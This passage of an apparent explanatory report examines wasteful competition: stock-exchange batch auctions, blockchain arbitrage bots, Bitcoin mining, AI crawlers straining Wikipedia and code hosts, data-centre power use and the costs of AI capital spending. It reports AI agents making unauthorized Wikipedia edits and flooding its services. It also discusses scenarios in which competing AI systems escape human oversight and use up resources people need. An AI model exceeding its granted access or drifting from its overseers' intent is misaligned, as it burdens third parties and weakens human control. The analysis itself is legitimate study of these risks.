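The best evidence from a real exchange comes from Taiwan, which made the opposite change. The Taiwan Stock Exchange held batch auctions every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared the exchange's hundred largest shares with South Korean shares over the same period. After the switch, market makers in Taiwan lost more to better-informed or faster traders. Investors also paid more to trade, except in the less heavily traded shares, where their costs stayed about the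 same because a fall in market makers' other costs and profits offset the losses.

The switch coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the comparison with South Korea can only partly correct for that. Taiwan's auctions also lasted five seconds, fifty times as long as a tenth-of-a-second auction. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) draws the opposite lesson from Taiwan, arguing that traders in a batch auction must wait to learn whether their orders went through, which could slow the correction of wrong prices. Citadel Securities is one of the world's largest high-frequency traders, so it has a stake in the answer. But Indriawan and colleagues also found mixed effects on how accurately prices reflected information, so their results don't show that batch auctions are better in every respect.

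Few exchanges have tried frequent batch auctions. Ravi Jagannathan, a finance professor at Northwestern University, notes that they "have not caught on" and calls for market experiments to find out why. One likely reason is that exchanges earn more when people trade more, and trading volume in Taiwan rose after the switch to continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues suggest that races probably caused the increase. The American exchange operator Cboe won approval in 2021 to hold batch auctions on one of its smaller exchanges, but planned to keep continuous trading alongside them. Exchanges can therefore benefit from a fierce contest, as the organisers do in Deng and colleagues' model.

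### How a bot searches for profit on a blockchain

Rivals can also compete by sending more attempts instead of faster ones. This happens on blockchains, shared records of transactions that many computers maintain together and add to in batches called blocks. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, a transaction can contain a small program, and its sender pays for the computation in units called gas. Rollups such as Base, Optimism and Arbitrum are separate networks that process transactions more cheaply and record a summary on Ethereum.

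People on these networks can trade one digital token for another through pools, which are programs that hold both tokens and set a price from the amounts they contain. A large purchase raises the price in one pool but not in others. A bot can then buy the token where it is still cheap and sell it where it has become expensive. On most rollups, the bot looks for such gaps as follows:

1. It sends a transaction without knowing whether a gap exists.
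2. When the network runs the transaction, the program inside reads the prices in dozens of pools.
3. If it finds a profitable route, it makes all the trades at once, within the same transaction.
4. If it finds nothing, it stops, and the bot's owner pays only for the computation.

The bot can't see pending transactions before sending its own, because these networks keep them private so that nobody can exploit them by trading first. It can read the prices at the end of the last block, but a purchase in the block now being built may create a price gap that a rival closes before the block is finished. The bot therefore has to place its own transaction in that block, just after a purchase it hasn't seen.

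Failed attempts cost a bot little because fees are low and it never makes a losing trade. Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) describes a bot on Base that made 12 cents from one successful transaction and paid a 2-cent fee. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from deciding which transactions enter a block and in what order.) The bot sent about 350 failed attempts for every success. If this success was typical, each failure had to cost less than about three-hundredths of a cent for the bot to make money. Including the failures, each success took about 132 million units of gas, although a simple arbitrage trade can take as little as 200,000.

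Sending many attempts raises the chance that one will land in the right place. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) models a network that puts transactions in random order, where the first attempt to run after a gap appears takes the profit. If bots send S attempts in total, the gap is equally likely to appear before the first attempt, between any two consecutive attempts, or after the last, which makes S + 1 possible positions. The bots miss the gap only if it appears after the last attempt. Each attempt earns 1/(S + 1) of the gap's value on average, and bots keep adding attempts until that average falls to the fee.

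If a gap is worth 10 cents and each attempt carries a fee of a tenth of a cent, the bots send 99 attempts and spend 9.9 cents. If the fee halves, they send 199 attempts and spend 9.95 cents. Halving the fee therefore hardly changes what the bots spend, but it roughly doubles the work the network does for them.

The model assumes that anyone can enter and that competition removes all profit. But Flashbots found that two operators accounted for more than 80 per cent of this activity on Base, so they may well have kept some profit.

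### How much of the networks the bots use

Flashbots reported that bots searching for arbitrage used more than half of the gas on several leading rollups while paying less than a tenth of the fees. On Optimism's main network, they used about 57 per cent of the gas and paid about 9 per cent of the fees. The claim about fees was slightly too strong for Base, where the bots paid 14 per cent in February 2025 by Flashbots' own figures.

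Flashbots builds systems for auctioning places in blocks, and its article recommends such an auction as the solution, so it had an interest in finding a large problem. A peer-reviewed study by Solmaz and colleagues, *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025), supports the article's main finding on gas but gives higher estimates for fees. The table shows the study's estimates of gas and fees for the first three months of 2025. It also shows the study's estimates, over a longer period, of how often arbitrage bots' transactions led to a trade. A dash means the study gives no comparable figure.

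| Network | Bots' share of gas | Bots' share of fees | Attempts that led to a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | 7% | – | 52.6% |
| Base | 51% | 23% | 6.3% |
| Optimism | 55% | 17% | 12% |

The fees probably differ in part because Solmaz and colleagues counted all transactions by arbitrage bots, while Flashbots counted only those that checked prices repeatedly and moved no tokens. Successful trades often incur higher fees than failed searches.

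The researchers suggest several reasons why Arbitrum had so little of this activity. It set a minimum fee, whereas fees on Base and Optimism could fall almost to zero. It also produced blocks about eight times as often and handled transactions in order of arrival, so a bot couldn't pay a low fee to wait at the end of a block and collect any gaps other users had created.

The bots can overload a network but not deplete it, because each new block has the same room whatever happened in the last one. But every computer that keeps a full copy of the network has to run the bots' failed searches, so its owner needs better hardware, and ordinary users pay higher fees when blocks are full. Etherscan, a service for looking up transactions, announced that it would end free automated access to its Base data because the volume had become too expensive to handle.

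Arbitrage also does some good by bringing prices in different pools back into line. But one successful transaction can do that, and the failed ones add nothing. In *To Wait or To Probe*, Wu and Öz counted 21 million successful arbitrage transactions and 986 million failed attempts on Base between June 2025 and February 2026. The successes used 1.3 per cent of the network's gas and the failures used 20.9 per cent.

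### Whether bots absorb added capacity

Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base raised its capacity from 15 to 26 million units of gas a second. Flashbots found that bots used almost all of the increase, while everyone else's use stayed at about 12 million. It concluded that competition among these bots had become the main limit on how far blockchains could grow.

That period seems to have been unusually bad, as more of the new capacity went to other users after February. Wang and colleagues estimate that bots absorbed about half of the capacity added to Base from its first large expansion in March 2024 to early 2025. Even so, from the start of the expansion to June 2025, the bots' use of gas grew 184-fold, while everyone else's grew about 11-fold.

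The model explains how bots can take most of an increase in capacity without eventually taking all capacity. When capacity is scarce, users bid fees up and bots can't profit from searching. As capacity grows, fees fall and bots enter, taking a larger share of each additional unit. Once fees reach the minimum the network allows, further capacity stays unused because neither users nor bots have any use for it at that price.

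If the number of users then grows, the bots' share of gas levels off. Suppose each unit of gas that ordinary users buy creates arbitrage opportunities worth 5 cents, and the minimum fee is 20 cents a unit. (Real amounts are far smaller.) Bots will spend nearly the full 5 cents, which buys a quarter of a unit, so they take about one unit in five, however large the network becomes. They would take half if the minimum fee were 5 cents, and a tenth if it were 45 cents.

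This result depends on opportunities growing in proportion to use. Wang and colleagues found this roughly true on Base, but on Arbitrum the profits from arbitrage and similar strategies grew faster than other trading. If that continued, the bots' share would keep rising. The model is therefore a good reason to doubt that bots must absorb all new capacity, but their share could still keep growing on some networks.

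The order of transactions within a block also affects how much bots search. If the network puts transactions with higher fees first, a bot has to pay more for an early place, where it is more likely to beat its rivals. In the model, this ordering reduces searching when many users compete for the early places. It helps less when few do, because bots can wait in the cheap places at the back and collect what remains. Bots on Base did tend to gather at the back. Between January 2024 and June 2025, the first half of each block contained 42 per cent of their gas use, compared with the 50 per cent expected from an even spread.

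Base and Arbitrum also differ in capacity, minimum fees and users, so Wang and colleagues did not compare them to test the effect of ordering. Their evidence on minimum fees is stronger, because Base introduced one in December 2025 and raised it in steps. Average gas use by bots fell by 40 per cent after the first step and by 55 per cent after the second, while everyone else's rose. The bots' use rose after the next two steps, possibly because more volatile prices created more opportunities, and fell again after the fifth. Over the whole period, their share of gas dropped from 27 per cent to about 10 per cent. Other market changes probably contributed, but the minimum fee made searching more expensive without driving ordinary users away.

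In July 2025, Base also began dividing each two-second block into parts lasting a fifth of a second, with little room for transactions in the early parts. This drove out the bots that read the most pools. Wu and Öz found that the remaining bots read fewer pools per attempt but tried more often, so about as many attempts failed, though they used less gas. Two months later, the launch of two new tokens drew in hundreds of bots, most of which left within weeks.

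### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin's designers deliberately built a contest into the system. To add a block of transactions to its record, a computer has to find a number that passes a mathematical test, and the only practical method is to keep guessing. This method is called proof of work. The computers' owners, called miners, compete for each block, and the winner receives new bitcoins and the fees from the block. A miner that makes 1 per cent of all guesses wins about 1 per cent of the blocks, as in Tullock's raffle, but miners spend their money on electricity instead of tickets.

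More guessing doesn't produce more bitcoins, because about every two weeks the system adjusts the difficulty of the test so that miners as a group still find one block roughly every ten minutes. If all miners double their computing power, each wins as often as before but uses twice the electricity. More efficient machines may not reduce total electricity use, because miners make more guesses when each one costs less.

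Bitcoin miners' total spending follows the value of the block reward. Since April 2024, miners have received 3.125 new bitcoins per block, or about 164,000 a year. At $100,000 each, these are worth $16.4 billion. If miners spent half of that on electricity at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, they would use about 137 terawatt-hours a year. A higher bitcoin price would draw in more machines, while the reward halves about every four years, which pushes some out.

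The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated in a 2025 report that Bitcoin used about 138 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 0.5 per cent of the world's electricity. The estimate draws on a survey of mining firms that together ran nearly half of the network's computing power. Mining also harms people who own no bitcoins through pollution, and sometimes raises their electricity bills. The economists Matteo Benetton, Giovanni Compiani and Adair Morse found that mining raised electricity prices for households and small businesses in upstate New York.

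Bitcoin's defenders reply that the spending buys security. Someone who wanted to reverse recent payments would need more computing power than all the honest miners together, so the more honest miners spend, the more expensive an attack becomes. Their effort is therefore useful, even though they make it only to beat one another. But the reward determines how much miners spend, and nothing ensures that the reward matches what the security is worth to users. Eric Budish, who also worked on the stock market studies, argued in 2018 that this protection is inherently expensive, because miners must spend continuously at a rate that is high compared with what an attacker could gain from a single attack.

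Ethereum used proof of work until September 2022, when it switched to proof of stake. Owners of its currency now deposit some of it as a guarantee, and the system chooses among them at random in proportion to their deposits. Those who cheat can lose their money. The draw does not use up the deposits, whereas proof of work uses electricity on every losing guess. Estimates put the fall in electricity use at more than 99.9 per cent. Supporters of Bitcoin object that proof of stake gives too much influence to people who already own a lot of the currency, so the two systems may not provide the same kind of security.

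### Letting rivals pay with money instead of effort

These contests arose without advanced intelligence or any desire for power. An arbitrage bot on Base follows four steps, and a mining machine only guesses numbers. Their owners wanted profit, and the rules rewarded whoever was faster, sent more attempts or made more guesses.

Changing the rules can replace some of that effort with payments. This reduces waste because somebody else receives the payment, while computing time spent on a failed search is lost. In a batch auction, traders compete by offering a better price, which benefits whoever takes the other side of the trade. On Ethereum itself, arbitrage bots bid for places in a block through auctions held outside the blockchain, and most losing bids never reach it. Solmaz and colleagues found that 95.8 per cent of these bots' transactions involving a trading pool on Ethereum led to a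 trade. The auctions are not the only reason for this high rate, because higher fees there also discourage blind searching.

Auctions take time, and Flashbots acknowledges that this limits how quickly a network can produce blocks. They also don't prevent all failed transactions. Arbitrum began auctioning faster access in April 2025, yet Wu and Öz cite evidence that about 22 per cent of the transactions sent that way still fail.

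Reducing the waste also requires someone who is able and willing to change the rules. Coinbase runs Base, so it could make every bot pay a minimum fee. A stock exchange can also change its rules but may lose business by doing so. Bitcoin has no owner, so moving it away from proof of work would need broad agreement among its users, including miners whose specialised machines would become nearly worthless.

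## What competition among AI developers takes from shared resources

AI companies compete for data, electricity and chips that other people also use. The rivals are the companies, not AI systems pursuing goals of their own. A crawler overloads a website because a developer sent it to collect text, and a data centre strains a power grid because its owner expects customers. We can therefore learn from such cases which shared resources are strained and who is harmed, but not what AI systems would choose to compete for.

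### Why crawlers gain while hosts pay

Developers gather training data with crawlers, programs that request web pages one after another and copy them. A server can answer only a limited number of requests a second, so requests from crawlers leave less capacity for readers. This makes the server a common-pool resource, unlike the text itself, which copying doesn't use up.

Suppose a page is worth a hundredth of a cent to a developer. Requesting it costs the developer a thousandth of a cent, and answering the request costs the site a tenth of a cent. For 10 million pages, the developer gains $900 and the site pays $10,000. The developer has no reason to stop, because it doesn't pay the site's bill. If it slowed down to spare the server, its rivals could carry on and have fresher data.

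Search engines had more reason than AI developers to be careful with the sites they crawled. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026), search engine crawlers identified themselves, slowed down when a server returned errors, and brought visitors back to the site. A chatbot that answers a question from a copied page often sends nobody back, so its developer loses less if the site suffers.

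Websites that host computer code are especially exposed to crawlers, because they store every past version of each file and build a page for any version on request. A project with 1,000 files and 10,000 saved versions can have up to 10 million such pages, although one command downloads its whole history. Downes (2026) quotes a complaint from Codeberg, a non-profit host, that crawlers try to read every page instead of using this command, which sets off database searches that take a lot of computing power.

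### What the load costs

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, has published some of the best figures. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reported that bandwidth used for downloading images and video had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, mostly because of bots. They made about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the requests that took the most computing resources to answer.

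The difference arises because Wikimedia keeps copies of popular articles in data centres near readers but has to fetch rarely read ones from its main data centres. People mostly read popular articles, whereas crawlers read everything. If the two percentages are comparable, a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to need a fetch from the main data centres.

Crawlers also use up the spare capacity that sites keep for emergencies. When the former American president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, and Wikimedia's network traffic doubled. Some of its connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers until engineers rerouted the traffic. Mueller and colleagues say that Wikimedia would normally have coped, but the growth in automated downloads had left less room.

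By March 2026, Wikimedia was blocking or slowing about a quarter of all automated requests, up to billions a day. This work takes up engineers' time as well as machines. One of the foundation's targets for 2026–27 is to halve the time its engineers spend fighting scrapers, as operators of abusive crawlers are often called (Datta, 2026, *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*).

In October 2026, Wikimedia said it had traced millions of requests to "rogue" agents run by OpenAI. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that the agents also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a public database service, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. OpenAI has not confirmed the connection, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*.

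These agents are closer than ordinary crawlers to AI systems acting on their own initiative. Some tried to fetch data from other websites through Wikimedia's tools. But others took notes on their tasks in a Wikimedia notepad, and Wikimedia found no evidence that agents had used its systems to coordinate. Their behavior looks more like a result of poor supervision than of competition for servers.

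Small sites such as SourceHut, which hosts code for programmers, have fewer engineers and less spare capacity. SourceHut's founder wrote in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (DeVault, 2025) that for months he had spent between 20 and 100 per cent of his time each week dealing with crawlers. SourceHut's public log for early 2025 lists two crawler incidents with a combined 505 hours (21 days) of downtime, though the whole site was not necessarily offline. During another incident in June 2026, SourceHut kept part of its service running by switching off many pages, which also disrupted ordinary users (SourceHut, 2026).

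Willis and colleagues cite outages at small code hosts as an example of AI systems already degrading shared resources. It is usually hard to tell which companies' crawlers are responsible, because many are disguised as ordinary browsers. Some send their requests through home internet connections, so each request seems to come from a different household.

Figures for the whole web are a poor measure of the damage. The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is "pay to crawl"* puts bots' share of web requests at 57.4 per cent in 2026, based on data from Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, but those bots include search engines and many other automated programs. In its review of 2025, Cloudflare attributed 4.5 per cent of requests for web pages to Google's crawler, which serves both search and AI, and 4.2 per cent to other AI bots. Fortune (2026) cites a report by HUMAN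 Security that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851 per cent in a year, but an increase that large usually means there was little such traffic to begin with. Both firms also have a commercial interest in these figures because they sell protection against bots.

### Whether free content is shrinking

Site owners can respond by blocking crawlers or charging them. Either approach creates the right to exclude that Gordon thought fisheries lacked. Wikimedia still lets anyone copy its pages slowly, but asks heavy users to buy a faster service. *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) reports that the companies that have signed up include Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The fee makes a developer consider a cost it could otherwise ignore, unless it can get the same pages free by disguising its crawler.

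Restrictions can also shut out people who do no harm. After Mueller and colleagues' article appeared, the Wikipedia editor HaeB objected that Wikimedia had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted them all had to request them one by one. Wikimedia's rules in April 2025 limited such downloads to 25 megabits a second. If its 144 million files averaged 4 megabytes each, copying them at that speed would take almost six years. This matters because the freedom to copy the whole collection lets volunteers start a rival site if they lose trust in the foundation.

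Mueller replied that a bulk download might help researchers but would not necessarily satisfy AI companies. Crawlers were also taking text that Wikimedia already offered in bulk, because their operators prefer one tool that works on every site. Poor alternatives to crawling therefore explain at most part of the load on Wikimedia.

Some independent code-hosting sites have gone offline. The maintainers of GnuPG, a free encryption program, took down the website for browsing its code in February 2026, and a developer quoted in *git.gnupg.org down until further notice* (Reiter, 2026) blamed AI scrapers. *Thank you, AI* (2026) describes how one programmer decided not to rebuild a personal code server and sent visitors to GitLab and GitHub instead, which kept the code free to read but left one fewer independent site hosting it.

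The supply of new content could shrink if fewer readers become contributors. Daily Dot's *It's really not fair* reports that human page views on Wikipedia fell by 8 per cent in a year, which the Wikimedia Foundation attributed to changes in how people search. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the foundation estimates that 7.7 million of about 1.5 billion readers donate. If the number of donors fell by the same proportion, the foundation would lose about 616,000.

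But fewer visits don't yet show that people are writing less. The same plan says that Wikipedia is not replacing its most active volunteers fast enough, but also that volunteers have noticed this for a long time, so AI can't be the only cause. There is good evidence that site owners are restricting access, and some evidence that independent hosts are closing. It is still unclear whether AI has reduced the amount of free material people produce.

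### Machine-written reports and code

AI tools can also use up volunteers' attention. The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data on billions of devices, began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in January 2026 that the share of reports describing a real flaw had fallen from more than 15 per cent to less than 5 per cent in 2025. Maintainers went from reading about seven reports for each real flaw to at least 20. Stenberg blamed much of the change on reports written with AI, and the project stopped paying for reports at the end of that month.

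A sender can generate a convincing report of a flaw in a minute and may win a reward, while a volunteer needs hours to show that the report is wrong. This imbalance resembles the one between a crawler and the site it crawls. Removing the reward gives senders less to gain, but it also takes money away from people who find real flaws.

Careful use of AI has helped curl. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent its developers a list of possible bugs he had found with AI-based tools, and they made about 50 fixes as a result. The number of machine-written reports is therefore a bad measure of harm. Researchers would need to compare the hours maintainers lose on false reports with the value of the fixes that AI-assisted reports lead to.

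Code hosts report a similar problem with whole projects. SourceHut (2026) wrote in August that projects written mainly by AI tend to run wasteful automated tests and use far more resources than others, and that their owners often abandon them. This was only part of its stated reason for restricting them. Codeberg also changed its rules to exclude projects written largely with AI, although *Codeberg Divides* argues that a host should be predictable and reasonably neutral about the software it accepts. A blanket ban is easier to enforce than a limit on each project's use, but it excludes projects that use few resources.

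### Electricity and water

Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but a large share in some places. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that they used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 485 in 2025, an increase of 17 per cent. The 2025 figure is less than 2 per cent of world consumption and about three and a half times the Cambridge estimate for Bitcoin. It covers all data centres, including those that store photographs or process payments. The IEA projects roughly 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3 per cent of the world total. That implies growth of about 14 per cent a year, somewhat slower than in 2025.

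Data centres used 22 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. Local shares like this matter more than global ones for bills and shortages, because a household can't use spare electricity from a distant country unless cables connect the two.

Households can pay more for power even if a data centre pays for every unit it uses. Suppose a region buys 100 units of power at 10 dollars each. A data centre adds 10 units of demand, and the price rises to 15 dollars because the extra supply comes from more expensive plants. The existing customers now pay 1,500 dollars instead of 1,000 for the same power. Most of the extra 500 dollars they pay goes to the owners of cheaper plants, so it is a transfer rather than waste.

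Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. In 2024 its legislature's audit commission estimated that their growing demand for electricity could add between 14 and 37 dollars a month, adjusted for inflation, to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040. Any increase will depend on how many data centres companies build and how regulators divide the costs.

A study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that electricity prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in American states where electricity use grew faster. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so additional customers can share it. But they push prices up when the grid needs new power stations and lines sooner than anyone can build them.

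Texas paused grid approvals in 2026. By late 2025, large users had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts to its main grid, over twice the highest demand that grid had ever met. Many of these projects will never be built. Developers apply in several places because a position in the queue is valuable. Engineers have to study each application, and a speculative one can delay a real project. A 2025 Texas law therefore requires large users to pay at least 100,000 dollars for a study and to disclose similar applications elsewhere in the state.

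A power grid differs from Gordon's fishery because an operator can refuse new users and charge existing ones. High electricity prices also encourage companies to build more power stations, whereas high fish prices only bring more boats. New supply can take years, and households may pay more in the meantime. The added demand overloads the grid but depletes nothing except the extra fuel that power stations burn.

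Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, roughly 0.1 per cent of what the country's public water systems withdraw. The share can be much larger locally. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Power stations that supply data centres also use water, often far from the data centres.

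Evaporating water to cool machines may deplete a slowly refilling aquifer, but not a full river. Companies can save water by cooling with air instead, but this usually takes more electricity, so it can shift the pressure from the water supply to the power supply.

### Memory chips

AI companies have also made memory chips scarce and expensive. Their processors need a fast type of memory that uses about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the world's working memory for computers. As they moved production to AI customers, they had less capacity for phones and personal computers. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand.

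The price of the largest version of the Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer popular with schools and hobbyists, rose from 120 to 145 dollars in December 2025 and to 205 dollars in February 2026. Its maker blamed the cost of memory. SourceHut, whose servers are also visited by the AI industry's crawlers, complained in August that AI was driving up the cost of the hardware it needs.

High prices for memory chips give manufacturers a reason to build factories, so buyers are not depleting a fixed stock. But factories take years to complete, and manufacturers may hold back because they remember earlier shortages that ended in a glut. Until supply catches up, buyers with less money go without or pay more, and much of the additional revenue goes to the three manufacturers.

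### The capital spending as a contest

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. The $725 billion is a quarter of what SIPRI estimates the world spent on its armed forces in 2025, although it includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

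Some of this spending is productive investment. A data centre that helps a hospital read scans or a programmer find a bug is useful, whoever owns it. Other spending may only keep a company level with its rivals. If all four companies double the computing power they use to train new models, their relative positions may not change, although users would still gain if the models improved.

Both kinds can show the same spending, revenue and profit in a company's accounts. Suppose a firm spends 10 billion dollars on a data centre and earns 12 billion from it. If the customers are new and could not have got the service elsewhere, the investment has created value. If they all came from a rival that would have served them just as well, the firm has spent 10 billion dollars to move customers from one company to another.

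Executives have said they fear falling behind. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. A company competing with rivals would reason this way, but so would a monopolist that expected demand to grow and knew that data centres take years to build.

Tullock's model doesn't settle the question either. Four equal firms in his raffle would together spend three-quarters of the prize, so a total of $725 billion would fit a prize of $967 billion. If the outcome depended a little more on spending, with r at 4/3, they would spend the whole prize, so the same total would fit a prize of $725 billion. Nobody knows the value of leading in AI well enough to choose between these figures, and the model would fit a much larger or smaller total equally well.

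The model also assumes that all the spending is lost, which is too pessimistic here. Part of it is a transfer to chip makers as profit. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI processors, keeps roughly three-quarters of its revenue after paying the direct cost of its products. Buildings and power lines can serve other customers later, as the fibre-optic cables laid during the internet boom of the 1990s did, but processors lose value much faster. If new AI models keep reopening the competition, as in Deng, Fu and colleagues' contests with fragile leads, companies may have to keep replacing processors without getting further ahead.

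To separate the two kinds of spending, researchers would need to know how much each firm would have built if its rivals had built less. Companies publish their total capital spending but not the forecasts behind it, and they can use the same processors to train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Researchers could look for an event that delayed only one firm, such as a refused grid connection, and check whether the others then cut their plans. If all four raise their budgets together, they may be reacting to one another or to the same growth in demand.

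## Whether rival AI systems would use up what humans depend on

People still decide how many data centres AI companies build. Several writers have argued that AI systems could take over such decisions, and that competition between those systems would then use up the land, water and energy on which people live. Nobody has observed anything of the kind, so the case rests on reasoning. It has five premises:

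1. Capable AI systems come to control most production.
2. They need more and more energy, land, water and materials to grow and to defend themselves.
3. A system that holds back loses ground to rivals that don't.
4. Nobody can enforce restraint, whether governments, owners or the systems themselves.
5. People need what the systems use up.

If all five premises are true, people lose things they need to live. The argument's proponents rely on some premises more than others, and none of them states the argument in exactly this form.

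### Which resources machines would miss

How much rivalry matters depends on whether the rivals need the resource themselves.

| Resource | Who needs it | What happens to the AI systems if it runs short |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, data networks, metals | People and AI systems | They lose too, so they have a reason to stop |
| Land to build on | People and AI systems | They compete for it, but building on it does not destroy it |
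| Fertile soil, breathable air, drinking water | Mainly people | They lose little or nothing |

Rivals may overuse a resource even when each has a reason to stop. The countries in the great fish war all wanted fish in later seasons and still overfished. But such rivals would at least gain from an agreement to use less.

Rival AI systems would have no motive to protect farmland that none of them needs. Its loss would be an externality, and AI systems that cooperated perfectly could cause it too. Two systems might each spend half of their output on weapons against the other and half on factories that cover farmland. If they made peace and spent everything on factories, the farmland would disappear twice as fast.

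A story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), ends with three automated organisations covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. They agree to divide the planet into three sectors to avoid a conflict. Each then expands as fast as it can within its own sector, partly to prepare for a future war, and people still lose their farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

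AI systems can therefore cause this harm without being rivals. They could also compete fiercely for computer chips or empty desert and leave people with everything they need. Rivalry makes the difference when people can manage with what cooperating systems leave but not with what competing systems leave. In the four-player token game, players who cooperate take 46 tokens in total and players who compete take 73.6. If a nearby village can manage as long as the total stays below 60, only competition harms it. If the village needs the total to stay below 40, it suffers either way.

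### How machines might come to control production

Critch's main story begins with software that helps managers run companies. The software becomes good enough to replace the managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities trade more and more with one another, until together they can operate without any other companies. Critch calls this network the production web. It sells people very cheap goods, so nobody has a case against it under competition law, where the test is whether consumers are worse off. By the time people realise that the companies are not protecting human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

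Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate quickly enough to keep handling the companies' money. The ending stays the same, which illustrates his claim that pressure to produce more drives the process no matter who carries out each step. If he is right, correcting or switching off one company's system would not be enough to prevent that ending. But the retellings can't prove his claim, because Critch chose the endings as well as the details.

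*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains in more detail why an automated economy might stop serving people, even if no AI system seeks power. Today's economy serves people partly because it depends on their work and spending. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of economic output, and payments for labour are about 60 per cent. If AI systems do the work, people earn less and spend less, so companies have less reason to make what people want. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose customers and investors to firms that let AI systems act freely.

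Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano, who both work on making AI systems do what people want, objected to Critch's post in the comments. Kosoy said the systems in the stories fail in the ordinary way, by not pursuing their own users' goals. Christiano agreed that competition would make companies automate, trade and invest heavily, but saw no reason this would stop them from using the proceeds for their shareholders. If food and oxygen were running out, a system that served its owners well would work hard to secure some for them.

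Critch replied that a system can serve its owners well at first and worse over time. He imagined a company whose automated chief executive regularly checks its decisions with the board. The checks make the company slower than its competitors, so the board tells the executive to check less often. Every board wishes the others would stop reducing these checks, but they reach no agreement. Christiano sees a system that keeps its owners satisfied while moving further from what they want as a standard example of the failure safety researchers are trying to prevent.

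Part of this dispute is about what to call the failure, but the objection is strong against a story in which everyone dies. Shareholders breathe the same air as everyone else, so a system that let them suffocate would serve them very badly. The objection is weaker when the victims own nothing, because a system that faithfully serves the owner of a mine may poison a river the owner never drinks from. Getting each AI system to do what its owner wants would therefore protect owners much better than other people.

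### How fast their demand could grow

Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but their demand could grow large quickly. They used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17 per cent more than in 2024, while the world generates roughly 32,000 terawatt-hours a year. If their use kept growing by 17 per cent a year, it would double about every four and a half years and equal today's world output in about 27 years.

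This calculation assumes that a single year's growth rate continues for 27 years, so it is not a forecast. At 14 per cent a year, roughly what the International Energy Agency's projection for 2030 implies, the same calculation gives 32 years, and at 5 per cent it gives 86. Each doubling also needs twice as many customers, chips and power lines, or better use of the existing ones, and rising electricity prices would slow the expansion. Even if data centres did use as much electricity as the world generates today, they would not necessarily leave people without power, because companies would have built new power stations along the way.

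Space limits how much solar power can be collected, even though the Earth receives about 47,000 times as much energy from the sun as the world generates in electricity. If solar farms produced 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night, they would need about 365,000 square kilometres to supply all of today's electricity, slightly more than the area of Germany. Supplying a hundred times as much would take about a quarter of the world's land, more than twice the area now under crops. If demand grew by 17 per cent a year, it would reach that level in 29 years.

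Panels can go in deserts, on roofs or in space, so expansion wouldn't have to start with farmland. The calculation shows that abundant sunlight can postpone a conflict over land by decades, but can't prevent one if demand never stops growing. Endless human population growth would also lead to conflict over land, since a population that grew by 1 per cent a year would be more than 10^43 times as large after 10,000 years. Proponents of the argument therefore have to explain why AI systems would keep expanding when they could stop, and most of them cite competition.

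### What competition adds

Competition can leave rivals with little to spare for anyone else. In Tullock's raffle for 100 dollars, ten rivals spend 90 dollars between them, which leaves them with 10. They would have to give up all of that to give people 10 dollars. A single system that held the 100 dollars could give people the same amount and keep 90, though it might give nothing.

Competition may also remove generous systems. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models how far such selection could go among colonists spreading between stars. He assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an unsettled star, so whoever arrives first gets it. Each colony gathers resources for a while and then launches "seeds" towards other stars, though most are lost on the way.

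If ten seeds from each colony at the front of the wave survived, the colonists' numbers would grow tenfold every generation. Some could give up part of that growth to travel faster, for example by launching sooner with fewer seeds. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until, on average, only one seed from each colony survives. The colonists at the front then put everything they gain into staying there, as in a contest where rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth trying to win it.

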